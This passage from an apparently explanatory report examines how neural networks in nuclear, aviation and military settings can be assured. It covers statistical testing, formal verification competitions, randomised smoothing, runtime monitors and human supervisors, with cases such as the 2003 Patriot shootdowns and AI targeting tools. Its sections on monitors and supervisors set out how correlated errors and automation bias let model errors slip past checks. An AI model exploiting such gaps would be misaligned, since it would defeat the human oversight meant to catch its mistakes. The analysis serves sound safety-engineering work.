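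An underwater vehicle that inspects a company's own pipeline could plausibly reach SIL 1 or 2 in this way, because nobody is trying to deceive it and its surroundings change slowly. The same tests of a missile seeker or drone detector would cover only ordinary conditions, so a reliability claim would have to exclude deliberate deception or treat it separately. A language model that answers open-ended questions in a command post is even further from reaching these levels, because nobody can write down its operational profile or label its answers in bulk.

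Independent safeguards can often reduce the reliability required of a safety function, and so the number of tests it needs. The pressure vessel in the earlier example needed a shutdown function that failed on at most 0.0005 of demands, which would take 5,990 tests without a failure. Adding an independent relief valve that works nine times out of ten raises the limit to 0.005 and cuts the number of tests to 598. A second independent, equally reliable valve would cut it to 59.

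## What can be proved about a neural network

A detector that has passed 2,995 tests can still fail on the next image, because each test covers one input. Formal verification covers a whole set of inputs at once. An engineer states which inputs a network may receive and which outputs are forbidden, and software then tries to prove mathematically that

for every x in X, f(x) is not in S

where f is the network, X is the set of allowed inputs and S is the set of forbidden outputs. For a network that controls a cooling valve, X could be every combination of readings with the water above 80°C, and S could be every command that closes the valve.

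Verification software either proves that no allowed input gives a forbidden output, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time. A proof, like a test record, no longer applies once engineers retrain the network, but for a small network they may be able to redo it in seconds.

### A network with two inputs

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

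ReLU is a common building block of neural networks that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.

The simplest method, interval bounds, works out the range of each quantity in turn. Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU gives something between 0 and 1, and their sum is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to be useful, because the method treats the two terms as unrelated when in fact they can't both be large.

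Splitting the problem into cases fixes this. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the second term is zero and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₂ is larger, the first term is zero and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the proof is complete.

A cleverer kind of bound avoids the split. For any z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both terms gives

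y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel because the lines bound each term as a function of the inputs. Linear bound propagation carries such lines through a network layer by layer. In a deep network, the small gaps between the lines and the true values add up. Where this makes the bounds too loose, most leading tools split a few ReLUs into cases and recompute the linear bounds for each case.

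Each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative can double the number of cases, so ten give up to 1,024 cases and 300 give up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The software can usually rule out huge groups of cases together, but not always. As *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes, the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast on every network as networks grow. Tools for large networks therefore usually give up completeness, so they fail to prove some true statements. Apart from bugs, they still don't accept false statements as proved.

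### Robustness around one image

The statement that researchers prove most often about image classifiers is **local robustness**. For an image x that the network labels c, and a small number ε, it requires

f_c(x′) > f_j(x′) for every other label j and every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i

Here f_c(x′) is the network's score for label c, and xᵢ is one colour value of one pixel. The formula means that changing each value by at most ε cannot change the label. Researchers often measure ε in steps of 1/255, the smallest brightness change an ordinary digital image can record.

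Local robustness does not show that the label is right, since a network that labels every image "truck" is robust around every image. It also doesn't cover most of the changes that matter outdoors, because a shadow or a quarter turn of the vehicle alters many pixels by far more than one or two steps. It applies to one image at a time, and an engineer can't require it for all possible images because any classifier that uses two labels has to switch between them somewhere.

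These proofs rule out every attack within the set of inputs they cover, however skilled the attacker, which trial attacks cannot do. They do not cover attacks such as painting a vehicle or printing a pattern on a T-shirt.

### From collision avoidance to the 2026 competition

Early verification software was practical only for networks with one hidden layer and a few neurons, according to *Towards Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2018). The breakthrough was Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017. It splits a ReLU into cases only when it has to.

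Researchers have tried to prove properties of the neural networks in ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Engineers had trained 45 small networks to replace a very large table of advice. Each has 300 neurons, five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and five outputs, one for each possible instruction. These networks suit proofs unusually well because every input has a physical meaning and experts can write down what the advice should be. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, by Genin, Papusha and colleagues, gives an example: if the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the system should not raise an alert. Some of the original proof attempts took days, and others never finished.

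ACAS Xu is now an easy case. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu statements within a limit of 116 seconds each, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47. Not all 47 are dangerous faults, because the competition applies some statements to networks they were not originally intended for.

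Each question in the competition consists of a network, a statement about it and a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. The 13 tools ran on rented computers of equal cost, and the main track had 3,373 questions. The winner, α,β-CROWN, comes from a team at the University of Illinois and combines linear bounds with case splitting on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 questions, or 94%. The table shows its results on some of the networks.

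| Networks | Learned parameters | Time limit per question | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | about 6 minutes on average | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small photographs, 100 labels | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
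| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Large photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

No questions were left open for VGG-16, the largest network in the table, but 77 were left open for the transformers, which are about 2,000 times smaller. Size alone does not determine how hard a network is to verify. Some of the VGG-16 questions allow only one pixel to change, while the transformer questions allow every pixel to change. Transformers, the design behind large language models, also use more complicated operations than ReLU, which are harder to enclose with straight lines. The proposers of the photograph and transformer questions had removed the cases that simple bounds could prove, so the results understate how often a proof succeeds on an ordinary image.

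The traffic-sign result is the most worrying for anyone who wants to use cameras on military vehicles. Two of the three networks correctly read more than 95% of German signs in ordinary tests. But no tool proved robustness around any image, and for 36 of the 45 questions α,β-CROWN found an altered image that changed the network's answer. The permitted changes ranged from 1 to 15 brightness steps, and 15 is fairly large. These networks store most of their parameters as +1 or −1 to save computing power, so they may not be typical.

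Developers can train a network so that proofs about it are easier to find, but this makes it less accurate. On the photograph collection that Dong and colleagues used, one such network labels 83.5% of images correctly, compared with 91.5% for the ordinary classifier in that study. α,β-CROWN proved that the network is right and robust to changes of two steps on 66.0% of images, and it had not settled another 6.6% after 1,000 seconds each. A network trained for changes of eight steps is right on 57.2% of images and provably robust on 35.5%. Counting every image without a proof as a failure gives a failure rate of 34% in the better case, and SIL 1 allows at most 10%. The proofs support only this count, although it is harsh because many of those images would cause no trouble in use.

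### Who checks the software that finds the proofs

A safety case that relies on a proof also relies on the program that produced it. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that the organisers rejected because it was wrong or its counterexample was invalid. NeuralSAT had 94 rejected answers but still came fourth. α,β-CROWN had one, in a set of questions its own team designed to contain hidden counterexamples.

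The organisers can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. The Australian tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions. α,β-CROWN reported only 123, though it solved far more questions than ACT on the photographs. ACT may have a better method for transformers, but the proposers had removed most of the images with known counterexamples, so almost nothing in that set could expose a mistake.

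The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no rejected answers in the main track, and its developers had an AI coding assistant write it in two months. An assessor might be uneasy about a proof from software that no person wrote line by line. The best remedy for any tool is to make it output each step of the proof so that a small, simple program can check them. Ladner and colleagues describe this as a longer-term goal for the competition.

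Rounding is a smaller problem. Many tools assume exact arithmetic, but computers round at every step, so a network proved never to exceed 1 might output 1.0000001. Engineers can leave a margin, for instance by proving a limit of 0.99 when the plant's limit is 1.

### A network inside a control loop

Each of the 186 answers about ACAS Xu concerns one piece of advice at one moment. Whether an aircraft collides depends on a series of decisions made as it moves, and Genin and colleagues ask whether it is possible to verify the safety of such a system even in principle. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical* (2019) also notes that tools for checking a single evaluation of a network do not ensure safety over many.

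A simple controller shows the difficulty. Suppose a network corrects the pressure in a vessel once a second. If the pressure is e bar away from its target, and the network changes it by n, the new error is e + n. The engineers start with errors of up to 10 bar either way, and there are two true statements they could prove about the network:

- The correction n is always between −7 and 7. After one second the error could then be as much as 17 bar, which is outside the range the proof covered, so they can conclude nothing about what follows.
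- The correction is always within 1 bar of −0.6e. The new error is then within 1 bar of 0.4e, so it is at most 5. It stays inside the original range for good.

A proof about the loop therefore has to connect the output to the state of the plant. **Reachability analysis** does this for more complicated systems. The software starts with a set of possible states, bounds what the network could do from each, uses the physics to enclose every state the plant could reach next, and repeats. If no enclosure contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the period analysed. Because each enclosure is slightly too big, the errors can grow with every step until the method cannot prove that a safe system is safe. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, used this approach to seek proofs for a whole system, in which a physical process changes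 continuously and a network acts at intervals.

Researchers compare tools for such systems every year. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* describes five tools and 12 test systems in 2024, and some of the tools were up to ten times faster than before. The 2026 neural network competition also included networks that control a simplified drone. The tool α,β-CROWN settled all 80 statements about the controller's stability, proving 68 and disproving 12. However, a second small network approximated the drone's physics, so the proofs apply to the real drone only as far as that approximation is accurate.

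In industrial plants, a neural network usually has to work alongside an ordinary industrial controller, which raises a further issue. *Verification of Neural Networks Meets PLC Code* (Lopez Miguel, 2023) examines this for the cooling towers of CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where engineers worry about the lack of safety guarantees. The towers are not reactors, but they use the same kind of equipment, and their process has few inputs. Processes with few inputs are the most promising place for proofs in a nuclear plant, especially if the network only fine-tunes settings.

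### Guarantees from noisy copies

**Randomised smoothing** gives a weaker kind of guarantee without analysing the inside of the network, so it works for networks that are too big or complicated for proofs. The engineers add random noise to an image many times, run the network on every noisy copy and use the label that comes up most often. If the most common label has a probability of at least p (more than one half) under noise of standard deviation σ, no change to the image smaller than

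R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result of this vote. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations (0.975 becomes 1.96, for example). R measures the total change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.

The only uncertainty comes from sampling. Suppose colour values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25, and all 1,000 noisy copies get the same label. By the arithmetic for failure-free tests, p is then at least 0.997 with 95% confidence. This makes R equal to 0.25 × 2.75, or about 0.69. Using 10,000 copies would increase R by only a quarter. The 95% confidence applies to each image separately, so the guarantee could be wrong for about 50 of 1,000 images unless the engineers ask for higher confidence.

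A total change of 0.69 is small. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of 1.73, which is outside the guarantee. If an attacker spreads the change evenly over a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, each value can move by less than half a brightness step. The guarantee also applies only to the vote, not to the original network. Noise this strong usually makes the labels less accurate. Running a network 1,000 times for each image may be acceptable for a weld radiograph, which doesn't need a result within a second, but is much harder to accept for a missile seeker.

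### A tank has no formula

The main obstacle to proofs about perception is the lack of a formal specification, which also troubles safety engineers and which better verification software doesn't remove. An engineer can express "above 80°C, never close the valve" in terms of the network's inputs, but can't do the same for "if the picture shows a tank, say so". *Generate and Verify* (2020) concludes that most of the properties people want from a perception system cannot be formally specified. Researchers prove local robustness partly because they can specify it formally.

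Robustness proofs around test images leave nearly everything between the images uncovered. One set of statements to be proved in the 2026 competition concerns a camera that moves slightly, typically by up to 0.01 millimetres either way, while a network identifies objects in a room. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 statements. Covering one centimetre of movement in a single direction would take 500 such proofs placed end to end, and a camera on a vehicle also turns, shakes and gets dirty.

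*Generate and Verify* proposes a way round this. Developers train a second network to generate images from a few meaningful numbers, such as position, and connect it to the network they want to check. The proof covers every image the second network can produce over a range of those numbers. The competition included an example for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. The inputs in this example are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Nine tools settled all 60 questions about it.

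With this method an engineer can state a requirement in physical terms, such as "within 5 metres of the centre line, the steering error is small". But the proof applies only to drawn images, so it doesn't cover a wet taxiway if the drawing network never learned to draw one. Engineers still have to show by testing that the drawings resemble what the camera will see. For a tank under camouflage netting, the drawing network would need examples of netting that the enemy may not have used yet. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019), which examined a network from the car maker Audi, used machine learning in a similar way to describe the input conditions. It also found that simple interval bounds could be far too loose.

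### Language models

Proofs are harder for language models. The inputs are easy to define as all prompts up to some length, but there are too many to test them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of just ten tokens. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a checker that can only run a model and look at its answers may, in the worst case, have to try every prompt.

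One proposed approach is to convert the model into a weighted automaton, a much simpler machine with a fixed number of states, which mathematicians already know how to analyse. So far the conversion is approximate and covers only a transformer with one layer. From the first step onward, it also uses information about the last token, which a machine reading the sentence in order would not yet have.

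Some results do cover the internal workings of real language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies statements about attention, the mechanism by which a model relates words to each other, in GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. In the second of its 12 layers, the method certified 47.9% of one group of 480 statements under very small changes to the numbers that represent the words, a large improvement on the 0.2% certified by an older technique. But the statements describe how one layer behaves around five sample texts, not whether an answer is true. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the models in the hallucination tests described earlier, is more than 3,000 times larger than GPT-2.

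Other work verifies a small classifier attached to a language model. In one set of competition questions, the language model turns sentences into lists of 30 numbers, and a classifier with about 4,000 parameters uses them to decide, for instance, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The researchers drew a box around the numbers for several rewordings of a sentence and asked whether every point in the box gets the correct label. The best tools settled all 1,080 questions, proving that this was true for 418 and finding counterexamples for 662. Many of the counterexamples may not match any real sentence. The proofs do not cover the language model that produced the numbers, or rewordings that fall outside the box.

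None of this work covers what a large model does in use. Even with unlimited computing power, proving that a model translates intercepted calls correctly would first require someone to define what counts as a wrong translation for every possible call.

### What a proof can add to a safety case

Proofs are most useful for small networks whose inputs are physical measurements. Engineers can prove that a controller never gives a certain command in certain conditions, that its output stays within a range, or that a prediction moves in the right direction. For example, they can prove that a pump's estimated remaining life never rises as its wear increases. Some requirements for the competition's aircraft-parts networks are of this last kind, and several tools settled all 62 questions about those networks. The 17 counterexamples also give developers exact inputs to investigate before anyone installs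 the network.

A proof can also reduce the work needed to support a reliability claim. Suppose engineers prove that a controller never gives a forbidden command while its readings stay within stated ranges. They then record 2,995 independent sets of readings from the plant, and all fall within the ranges. With 95% confidence, at most one set in 1,000 falls outside, so the controller gives the forbidden command at most that often. The readings don't need labels, because a few lines of code can check whether they are in range. However, the recordings need to include the conditions in which the forbidden command would be dangerous, and those conditions may be rare.

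The proof covers what the network does with its readings, not whether they are correct. If a sensor sticks at 60°C while the water reaches 95°C, the readings are within range and the network may close the valve as proved. The hazard analysis has to deal with the sensor separately.

For a simple limit, such as a maximum valve opening, a conventional limiter does the same job as a proof and still works after the network is retrained. A proof is more useful when the limit depends on several readings at once, or when a limiter that cut in too often would itself cause problems.

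## Whether monitors and human supervisors can make up for an unreliable model

Tests support only modest reliability claims for most neural networks, and proofs cover only the properties that engineers can write down. An operator who still wants to use AI where it could cause a hazard will usually rely on the second of NCC Group's three claims, that other equipment or people will prevent the hazard when the AI goes wrong. *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026), a paper from the Halden control-room research project in Norway, points out that AI engineers may talk about 94% correct answers, while nuclear process control needs failure rates of around one in a million. If both figures counted the same events, the other safeguards would have to stop all but one in 60,000 of the model's errors.

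### From input check to handover

Suppose a driverless vehicle moves containers of nuclear material around a fenced site, and a neural network chooses its speed and direction. A runtime monitor would surround the network with conventional equipment that works in this order:

1. **Check the inputs.** Simple software tests whether the vehicle is inside its operational design domain, for example whether it is on a permitted road and whether every sensor is responding.
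2. **Let the network decide.** It proposes a speed and a direction.
3. **Check the output.** A program with no learned parts refuses any speed or route outside fixed limits. A laser scanner also stops the vehicle if anything is too close in front.
4. **Fall back.** If a check fails, the brakes bring the vehicle to a halt, which is its safe state.
5. **Hand over.** A person finds out what happened and drives the vehicle remotely or restarts it.

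The monitor has to act early enough for the vehicle to stop. Suppose, with invented figures, that the scanner reliably detects a person 10 metres ahead, the brakes take half a second to respond, and the loaded vehicle then slows by 1.5 metres per second every second. At a speed of v it needs 0.5v + v²/3 metres to stop. That is 4.5 metres at 3 metres a second but 15 metres at 6 metres a second, so the speed limit has to be about 4.7 metres a second (17 km/h), which engineers can calculate without knowing anything about the network.

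Britain's Military Aviation Authority recommends monitors of this conventional kind for aircraft. Bye describes the same idea for a chemical tank, where a learned controller kept the level steady after engineers found they could not use a classic one. If such a controller has few inputs and outputs and a separate safety system can shut the process down, the safety claim can rest on that system.

Input checks are difficult because a condition such as "light enough to see a person" is not a single number, and NCC Group thinks it may be infeasible to check automatically whether an image meets it. Developers can train a second model to spot unfamiliar images, but it learns from the same data and is hard to assure for the same reasons, so NCC Group advises against relying heavily on it. Monitoring the original network's internal signals for signs of uncertainty is weaker still, because the warning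 comes from the network being checked. A site operator can often change the surroundings instead, by installing lamps along the route and a light meter that stops the vehicle if a lamp fails.

A monitor can also stop the machine too often. Suppose it catches nearly every error but also flags 2% of correct outputs. If the network errs on 100 demands in 1,000, the monitor raises about 99 true alarms and 18 false ones. If a better network errs on only 2, the monitor raises 2 true alarms and 20 false ones. Each alarm is therefore less likely to be correct with the better network, and NCC Group warns that operators may come to ignore a device that often raises false alarms.

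### If the monitor knew the right answer

NCC Group's point about specifications implies a limit on conventional monitors. A monitor that could work out the right answer for every input would make the AI unnecessary, so the monitor has to be less capable than the model it checks.

A monitor can still be useful if its task is easier than the model's. A vehicle's laser scanner cannot distinguish a person from a road sign or a plastic bag, but it can detect an obstacle. The vehicle will sometimes stop for a bag, which wastes a minute. Since 2014, some American F-16 fighters have carried a system that predicts the aircraft's path, compares it with a terrain map and pulls the aircraft up if it is about to hit the ground. The US Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots. It takes no account of tactics, and it would work just as well if a neural network were flying.

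Both examples depend on a simple measurement that reveals the hazard and a cautious action with only minor consequences. Air defence usually has neither. No simple measurement separates a friendly aircraft from a hostile one, and mistaking either for the other can kill people.

An unreliable model can still be useful when its answers are hard to find but easy to check. NCC Group gives the example of a model that proposes designs, which engineers then test with conventional calculations. The model can be wrong most of the time if the calculations reliably pick out the good designs. But a check that is good enough for a few proposals may not be good enough for thousands. Suppose a model produces 10,000 bad designs and 5 good ones, and the calculations pass all the good designs but also one bad design in 1,000. About 15 designs will pass, and about 10 of them will be bad.

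Where no conventional check exists, the monitor may have to be another neural network. NCC Group accepts that this may be the only way to monitor some complex behaviour. The safety case then depends on two unreliable components making different mistakes.

### Multiplying two failure rates

Suppose a model errs on 1 demand in 10 and its monitor misses 1 error in 100. The system fails only if both go wrong:

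system failure rate = (rate at which the model errs) × (rate at which the monitor misses those errors)

If a model fails on 1 in 10 demands, its monitor or supervisor fails on 1 in 100, and the two fail independently, the probability that both fail is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000 demands. That is the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3, although the model alone barely reaches SIL 1.

The monitor's miss rate has to reflect the errors that this model actually makes. Suppose the monitor missed 1 in 100 false outputs that engineers inserted at random during normal operation. The model's real errors may be harder to catch, because whatever confuses the model may also confuse the monitor. If the model errs on 1 in 10 demands and the monitor misses 1 in 20 of those errors, the system fails on 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 of demands, or 5 in 1,000.

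Fog could produce exactly this result. In the table, the model and the monitor have no connection except that both work badly in fog.

| | Clear weather (90% of demands) | Fog (10% of demands) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model errs | 5% | 55% | 10% |
| Monitor would miss an error | 0.11% | 9% | 1% |
| Both | 0.006% | 4.95% | 0.5% |

Multiplying the 10% and 1% in the right-hand column of the first two rows gives a failure rate of 0.1%. The true rate is five times that, and almost all the failures happen in fog. Without information about how the model's and monitor's mistakes overlap, an engineer can claim only that the system fails on at most 1% of demands. That is the monitor's own failure rate, so the model contributes nothing to the claim.

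Engineers have several ways to estimate the overlap. For similar devices, such as two pressure sensors of the same make, they usually assume that some fraction of failures has a shared cause and disables both. For people, Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann defined five levels of dependence in a 1983 handbook for the NRC. If someone would normally miss an error with probability N, their method raises N according to how closely the task is tied to the one that has just gone wrong. The table applies this method to the example, where N is 0.01 and the model errs on 1 demand in 10.

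| Dependence | Formula | Chance that the supervisor misses the error | System failures per 1,000 demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.01 | 1 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 0.06 | 6 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 0.15 | 15 |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 0.51 | 51 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 100 |

Swain and Guttmann had plant staff in mind, not people checking a neural network, and choosing a level of dependence is a matter of judgement. But even "low" dependence removes most of the benefit calculated by assuming independence.

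Measuring how many of the model's real errors the monitor catches is better, but it takes a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses at most 1 error in 100, the team needs 299 errors with no misses. A model that errs on 1 demand in 10 needs about 2,990 labelled demands to produce that many. Multiplying the two rates gives a system failure rate of 1 in 1,000, but testing the whole system directly to that rate takes 2,995 demands, so the multiplication saves almost no work.

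A monitor reduces the testing needed when the evidence for it comes from a different source than the evidence for the model. Engineers can justify a mechanical stop or a short program for any input by analysing its design. Sensors that work on different physical principles also help, since darkness blinds a camera but not a laser scanner, though thick fog can affect both. The justification is weakest for a second network trained on the same images, because the team would have to assume that the two networks fail independently or run the full test.

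### What a supervisor needs

A monitor that cannot resolve a problem usually hands it to a person. NCC Group expects most nuclear uses of AI to have a human "in the loop", meaning that a person mediates all or key decisions. Supervisors can prevent harm only if they have enough time, evidence that does not come from the model, the skill to judge that evidence, and an action they can take to make the situation safe.

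The safe action matters most because it reduces the need for everything else. NCC Group divides error handling into steps, from suspecting that something is wrong, through finding the cause, to stopping the harm and correcting the fault. If there is a safe state, the supervisor can stop the harm on a suspicion and look for the cause afterwards. For example, reactor operators can shut down the plant before checking whether the instruments are right. Without a safe state, the supervisor has to get the diagnosis right at once.

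A radiographer who doubts the model can look at the film. The model's explanations of its own outputs are a poor substitute for such evidence, since NCC Group holds that current AI cannot meaningfully explain why it produced an output. Bye thinks it more realistic to show users the reasons and evidence for a conclusion than the model's inner workings.

Operators' skill is the condition most likely to fade. NCC Group says that operators should in a sense be able to do the task themselves, with conventional tools if necessary. But people who only watch a machine get less practice, and Bye doubts that they can still step in after a long time without acting. He suggests, as a "wild idea", that a system could mix bad advice with good to keep operators alert. Airports already do something similar by adding images of guns and bombs to X-rays of luggage. This keeps screeners attentive and measures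 how often they miss something, although planted threats may be easier to spot than real ones, as planted errors were in the monitor example.

Even skilled and attentive supervisors tend to focus on what the model flags. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, a presentation about regulators who review documents with AI, Stein (2026) warns that a reviewer can take the absence of a flag as evidence that there is nothing to find. For example, an inspector may carefully check the four cracks a model has marked and never look for one it missed.

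### Do soldiers follow wrong advice?

Automation bias is psychologists' term for excessive reliance on a machine. It includes acting on bad advice and failing to act because the machine gave no warning. The opposite, rejecting good advice from a machine, is called algorithm aversion. Until recently there was little evidence on how either affects military staff.

In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at the West Point military academy. Each cadet had up to 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. An algorithm or a human analyst then gave advice, which was sometimes wrong, and the cadet could change the answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same task in 2022.

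After adjustment for differences between the groups, cadets switched to the algorithm's advice in 8.3% of the cases where it was wrong, and the public did so in 18.2%. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%). That is sensible if the description is true, but it also means that a careless "tested" label would make soldiers check less.

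Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials and treat this as a sign of aversion. The figure is probably too high, because the analysis seems to include trials in which the cadet already agreed with the algorithm and had nothing to change. It contains 516 trials, close to the total of about 524 expected from 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions. For the same reason, the share of people who gave up a right answer for a wrong one is probably higher than 8.3%. The experiment also could not measure failures to act when the machine gave no warning.

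Israeli researchers used a more realistic setting in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July. They built a close copy of a real AI targeting aid and, according to the abstract reprinted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI, especially when many civilians might die. More detailed information removed the difference. The team found no automation bias.

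The result is good evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically obey a computer. It is weaker evidence that they can supervise one, because the study measured whether people approved a strike, not whether they spotted a wrong target. A supervisor who rejects a fifth of recommendations at random is suspicious of the machine but catches only a fifth of its errors. Extra detail can also make people accept a wrong recommendation as easily as a right one. Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limits.

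The human judgement meant to check a model may be poor to begin with. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes an Australian experiment in which 81 officer cadets watched film clips and decided whether to shoot a person emerging near their colleagues. Some clips carried a correct AI label, some a wrong one and some none. Neither correct nor wrong labels had a significant effect, even in a second round with darker, blurred film. The object in the person's hand mattered much more. In clear film, cadets decided correctly an estimated 94% of the time when someone in military clothing held a rifle, but only 32% of the time when the same person held an oddly shaped camera.

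The experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a modest effect of the labels. But a safety case that relies on the operator and the AI to catch each other's mistakes would have gained very little from either check in this experiment.

Studies outside the military point to conditions that make supervision worse. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, while all four of the others used experts doing something close to their real job. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI and corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra effort. A targeting screen that accepts a recommendation with one click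 but requires a written reason for a rejection would create the same problem.

Adding a second person may not fix the problem. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know* describes research in which flight crews followed wrong automated cues more often than crews with a paper checklist followed wrong information. The crews with automated cues also talked to each other less before deciding.

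### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is an air-defence system whose software classifies objects on radar and can recommend an engagement or, in its automatic mode, carry one out. On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

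The software had classified the Tornado as a missile attacking the battery's radar. A British board of inquiry found that the rules for recognising such missiles were too broad. The aircraft's identification signal had probably failed as well. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew could not easily check what they saw with other units. They had about a minute to decide, and their training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than false alarms.

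The crew lacked every condition for good supervision. They had little time, little independent information and the wrong training. They also had no safe state to fall back on, because holding fire against a real missile could have killed them.

A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, concluded in 2005 that the Patriot system was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust its software. Its designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, but Iraq fired only nine ballistic missiles at areas Patriot defended, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The panel estimated that Patriot units had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. Even if the software misclassified only one observation in a million, a few crews would have seen a friendly aircraft identified as a missile.

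The panel wanted operators to have more control. The extra caution was acceptable in a war with nine missiles, but it might let some through in an attack by dozens at once. Investigators could find the faulty rule in Patriot's software, but they might not have found a similar fault in a neural network.

Supervisors can also fail by overruling a machine that is right. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew rejected the identification. The US Navy's inquiry gave a slightly different account, in which the ship's data showed the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian signal while the crew believed it was descending towards them.

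### Eighty-six seconds for each target

The Patriot crew had one decision to make, whereas American forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of Operation Epic Fury. The teams that approve targets may soon have many more to check. War on the Rocks cites Project Maven's claim that its software has since reached 5,000 targets in a day, and a goal among intelligence officials of making 1,000 decisions an hour.

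A single reviewer working around the clock would have about 86 seconds for each of 1,000 targets a day. Real units have more people. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which an American corps using Maven, with about 20 staff, matched the output of a 2,000-person targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war. The table shows how much time 20 people working 12-hour shifts would have for each target at different rates, and how many reviewers a commander would need to check every target for half an hour.

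| Rate | One reviewer, no pause | 20 reviewers, 12 hours each | Reviewers needed for 30 minutes per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 a day | 86 seconds | 14 minutes | 42 |
| 5,000 a day | 17 seconds | 3 minutes | 209 |
| 1,000 an hour, all day | 4 seconds | 36 seconds | 1,000 |

The table suggests that 42 trained reviewers could give each target half an hour at 1,000 strikes a day, so an opinion article in Responsible Statecraft probably goes too far in saying that people cannot verify that many. An army that strikes thousands of targets a day can find that many reviewers. But the software is attractive because it needs fewer staff, and Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk to one person. The hourly goal is much harder to reconcile with checking, unless officials mean short bursts or very simple decisions.

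Even good supervision lets some errors through. If a tool gets 10% of 1,000 targets a day wrong and reviewers accept 8% of the wrong ones, about the rate for the cadets, they approve eight wrong targets a day. If the reviewers are hurried and accept half, they approve 50.

Accounts differ on how hurried reviewers have been in practice. Outside the Beltway's *Israel Used AI Machine ‘Lavender’ To Target Hamas* quotes the +972 report on the Lavender system, in which a source said that staff spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man. Kahn and colleagues, relying on later reporting by the *Washington Post*, think the claim that staff made decisions in seconds was probably wrong. They believe the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, better training for individual reviewers would not have helped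 much, because they were following policy.

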